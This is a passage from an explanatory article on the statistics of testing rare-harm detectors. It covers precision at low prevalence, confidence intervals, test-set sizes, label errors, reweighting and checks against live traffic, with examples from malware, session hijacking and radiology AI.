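| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% (0.24% to 0.95%) | 222 (104 to 419) | 20 |

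The low end of each precision range combines the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible FPR, and the high end does the reverse. Brabec and colleagues show that such a range contains the true precision with a confidence of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

Abbasi and colleagues' results table is similar, with AUROC, recall, FPR, precision at a 2% attack rate and alerts per 1,000 sessions. The alerts column shows the workload. With 20 hijacked sessions in every 1,000, the larger regression raises 203 alerts and the recurrent network raises 58. The table also includes a detector that scores sessions at random, as a chance baseline. A testing team could add recall at a fixed low FPR and calibrated average precision for readers who want to compare detectors across thresholds.

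### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose the example detector had flagged none of the 500 harmless conversations. Its calculated precision would be 100%, like that of the text classifier in Abbasi and colleagues' study. In *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Flater (2019) warns that the simplest textbook confidence interval makes such a result more misleading. The interval's width shrinks to zero when a test produces no false positives, so the weakest evidence looks the most certain. When Flater searched the web in 2018 for a way to calculate such intervals, the first result used this method.

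Flater prefers the Clopper-Pearson interval, which includes every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count, and the intervals in the report above use it. If the true FPR were 0.6%, a detector would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, so seeing none only rules out rates above about 0.6%. At that FPR and 90% recall, precision would be 13% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 1.5% at 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its FPR could still be as high as 3/n.

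The ten false alarms in the actual example also leave a wide range of possible precision. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, an FPR between 1.0% and 3.6% gives a precision between 2.4% and 8.5%, even if recall is exactly 90%. Including the uncertainty in recall widens the range only slightly, to the 2.3% to 8.8% in the table. The range is widest near a prevalence of 1 in 50, where precision could be from 33% to 66%. An operator might accept a detector with 66% precision but reject one with 33%.

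Brabec and colleagues show that, at every prevalence, this range of possible precisions is at most as wide as the larger of two ratios: recall's margin of error divided by recall, and the FPR's margin of error divided by the FPR. For a recall of 60% ± 6 points and an FPR of 0.1% ± 0.01 points, both ratios are 0.1, so the range is at most 10 percentage points wide. If the FPR's margin grows to ± 0.05 points, which is half of the FPR, the range can be 31 points wide, even though the margin looks tiny in a results table.

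The relative error in the FPR depends mainly on how many false alarms the test produces. Brabec and colleagues note that 10,000 harmless cases yield only 10 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. The example test also yields 10, from 500 cases at an FPR of 2%, so the relative error is about the same. Reducing it to about 20% takes 100 false alarms. For half of the example detector's flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its FPR would have to be 0.09%, and it would take about 111,000 harmless conversations to produce 100 false alarms at that rate.

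Showing that the FPR is low enough takes fewer cases than measuring it precisely. The table gives the number of harmless test cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that at least half of the flags would be correct if recall is 90%.

| False alarms in the test | Prevalence 1 in 100 | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 11,700 | 117,000 |
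| 10 | 1,860 | 18,800 | 188,000 |

The smallest tests are also the easiest to fail by bad luck. If a detector's true FPR is half the permitted maximum, it has only about a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,300 harmless conversations. In a test with 11,700 conversations, it has about a 57% chance of staying within the limit of five false alarms.

Samples this large take less work than they seem to, because testers don't have to label every harmless case. In a random sample of 111,000 live conversations with harm in 1 in 1,000, a detector with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.09% would flag about 200. Testers can count the false alarms by reading those 200, then estimate the FPR by dividing that count by 111,000, since almost all the conversations are harmless when harm is this rare.

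### Wrong labels

When the FPR is very low, a few labelling mistakes can outnumber the real false alarms. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 conversations labelled harmless, 20 of which are actually harmful. A detector with 90% recall correctly flags 18 of the 20, but all 18 count as false alarms. If the detector's true FPR is 0.01%, it also raises one real false alarm. The measured FPR is then 0.19%, which is 19 times the true rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, precision calculated from the measured FPR would be 32%, while the true figure is 90%.

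In this example, only 1 harmless label in 500 was wrong. Labels in security research are probably less accurate, because researchers often take them from services that combine the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and the programs disagree. The same number of mistakes among the harmful cases would matter little, because 20 wrong labels in 10,000 would change measured recall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

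Arp and colleagues advise testers to check labels by hand, for instance by re-reading the false positives or a random sample. Re-reading only the false positives biases the result, because every correction lowers the measured FPR. If the detector flags a harmless conversation that was mislabeled as harmful, the flag still counts as a true positive, and nobody re-reads it. It is fairer to have someone re-read a random sample of all the flags without seeing the original labels.

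Arp and colleagues say that uncertain cases must stay in the test set, which is the better approach for forecasting live performance because live traffic contains unclear cases too. Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 9% of the collection they drew from, reasoning that such apps would put detectors designed around a different definition of malware at a disadvantage. If 9% of harmless traffic is ambiguous and the example detector flags 20% of those ambiguous cases, its FPR on all harmless traffic would be 3.6%, against 2% on the clear cases alone. A report can show results for the ambiguous cases in a separate row.

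### Weighting the test set instead of thinning it

Some testers imitate a low prevalence by discarding harmful cases until the mix looks realistic. In the example, a tester would keep only 5 of the 500 harmful conversations to reach 1 in 100, and detecting or missing any one of them would change measured recall by 20 points.

In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues dropped sessions to reach the lower prevalence. They later kept every session and reweighted the results instead. For the larger regression at a 2% attack rate, the interval from the thinned data was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting. Intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, so thinning widened the interval about as much as discarding five-sixths of the data would.

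The *TESSERACT* papers require the share of malware in a test to be close to its share in the wild, and Kan and colleagues suggest discarding cases from the larger class to achieve this. Brabec and colleagues criticize this part of the original paper. The requirement itself is sound, since a headline score should describe performance on a realistic mix. Weighting the cases meets the requirement without losing data, and it lets readers choose a different mix later.

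### Checking the forecast against live traffic

Enriched test sets are useful for measuring recall, but live traffic is better for studying false alarms because it contains the harmless cases a detector will be run on in deployment. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, a study of software that finds four kinds of abnormality in chest x-rays.

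Rudolph and colleagues used six radiologists' readings of 563 images, from a collection with extra diseased cases, to measure the software's recall at every threshold. They then ran the software on 15,786 routine x-rays, all those of one type that a hospital took in 2018, and recorded the alert rate at the same thresholds, which required no labels. The resulting curve shows how many more alerts come with each gain in recall. They drew it separately for inpatients and outpatients, and had another radiologist read 400 routine images as a check.

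For lung nodules in inpatients, the curve showed that the manufacturer's threshold was too low. Raising it cut the alert rate from 38.7% to 22.0%, and the software still found 10 of the 11 nodule cases among the inpatient images the radiologist read. For fluid around the lungs in outpatients, the threshold was arguably too high. Lowering it raised recall from 46.8% to 87.2%, but also raised the alert rate from 10.6% to 44.0%.

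Rudolph and colleagues stop lowering the threshold when one more point of recall adds more than one point to the alert rate. They present this as an improvement on Youden's index, a common rule that maximizes TPR − FPR and ignores prevalence, but the two rules choose the same threshold if each class looks the same in the routine and enriched images. At prevalence π, one extra point of recall adds π points to the alert rate through true alarms and (1 − π) times the rise in FPR through false ones. Whatever π is, these add up to one point exactly when the FPR also rises by one point, which is where Youden's index stops. The thresholds differed in the study because the routine images did not resemble the enriched ones.

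This stopping point allows far too many false positives for rare harms. If the example detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the rule would give it a recall of 95% and an FPR of 4.8%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 2% of its flags would be correct. The curve is still useful because an operator can read off the recall for a given number of alerts.

The check also showed that recall measured on the enriched set may not carry over to other patients. At the same threshold, the software found 94% of inpatients with fluid around the lungs but only 64% of outpatients. The enriched images all came from emergency patients, and a single recall figure measured on them could not have been right for both groups. In harm detection, recall measured on one product or language may carry over just as badly to another.

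Some of the recall estimates are based on very few patients. At the lowest threshold for nodules, the software found all 11 inpatient cases, and the paper gives the interval as 100% to 100%, the zero-width interval that Flater warns about. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 11 out of 11 is 72% to 100%.

Operators of harm detectors can run the same comparison on unlabelled traffic. Based on the example's test, the expected alert rate is about 2.1% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. If the live alert rate is 0.5% at that prevalence and recall is still 90%, the test's harmless conversations were harder to classify than real ones, and precision is about 18% instead of 4.3%. Under the same assumptions, a live alert rate of 6% would mean a precision of 1.5%.

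Reviewers can then measure precision directly with a modest number of labels. If they label 500 random flags and 4.3% are correct, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. Recall is much harder to measure by random sampling. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked on this problem for Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort messages into rare categories such as travel or invoices. In one illustration, editors label 5,000 random emails, of which the classifier flagged only 160. The resulting recall estimate is 56.1% ± 6.2 points, a wider margin than the ± 5 points the company wanted. Shang and colleagues instead sample flagged and unflagged emails separately, with flagged emails overrepresented, and derive the split that gives the most precise recall estimate.

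That method works for categories that make up a few percent of emails, but not for very rare harms. For the example detector at 1 in 1,000, the best split of 10,000 labels would be about 450 flagged conversations and 9,550 unflagged ones. The unflagged ones would contain about one missed case, far too few to estimate recall. So for rare harms, evaluators can estimate precision from labelled live flags but have to estimate recall mostly from an enriched set.

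### When nobody knows the prevalence

In radiology, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) present recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics in *ESR Essentials*. They recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity together with precision and other measures that depend on prevalence, calculated for the hospital's own patients. They also ask for results by subgroup, the full table of outcomes at the main threshold, and a test on local data before use. They note that studies for regulatory approval commonly include about 50% diseased patients.

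One example is an approved tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of such scans show a clot, its accuracy is 95%, yet 63% of its flags are false. In every 1,000 scans, it would find 28 of the 30 clots and raise about 49 false alarms. On a test set where half the scans show a clot, 95% of its flags would be correct.

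Klontzas and colleagues conclude that these figures would have shown in advance that using the tool was not advisable, but that seems hasty. Fewer than two false alarms for each clot found may be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, since a missed clot can kill. The hospital can use precision to estimate how much extra reading to expect, but whether the tool is worthwhile also depends on how many of the clots the radiologists would have found without it.

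Often nobody knows the local prevalence. A company that sells a harm detector can't know how much misuse its customers will see. Public estimates also disagree. For Android malware, Kan and colleagues cite figures from 6% to 16.3% and settle on 10%. With the error rates implied by Drebin's F1 scores, precision would be 18% at a prevalence of 6% and 40% at 16.3%. Attackers can also change the rate at any time, so Kan and colleagues advise checking the estimate regularly.

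When prevalence is uncertain, a report should give precision at a range of prevalences. A report that omits prevalence still implies one, because a precision of 97.8% from a balanced test set applies to deployment only if half of the traffic is harmful, which is almost certainly wrong. The range should cover every prevalence that the operator thinks possible, and perhaps go a factor of ten lower.

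The report can also state the prevalence at which the detector stops being useful. That depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept for each true one. If the lowest acceptable precision is p, the limit is the prevalence where

π / (1 − π) = (p / (1 − p)) × (FPR / TPR).

For the example detector, the limits are:

| Lowest acceptable precision | False alarms per true alarm | Useful down to a prevalence of | Range from the test's uncertainty |
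|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 25 to 1 in 97 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 406 | 1 in 216 to 1 in 865 |
| 5% | 19 | 1 in 856 | 1 in 454 to 1 in 1,826 |

A reader can use this table without knowing the exact prevalence. An operator who accepts nine false alarms per true one can use the detector if they are sure that harm occurs in more than 1 conversation in 200. At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, the detector would raise 44 false alarms for each true one and fail all three standards.

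An operator's estimate may straddle the limit, for example if they think harm occurs in somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000 conversations. A short trial can show which side of the limit the true rate is on. If the test's error rates hold, 500 randomly sampled flags would include about 65 harmful conversations at a rate of 1 in 300 and about 7 at 1 in 3,000.
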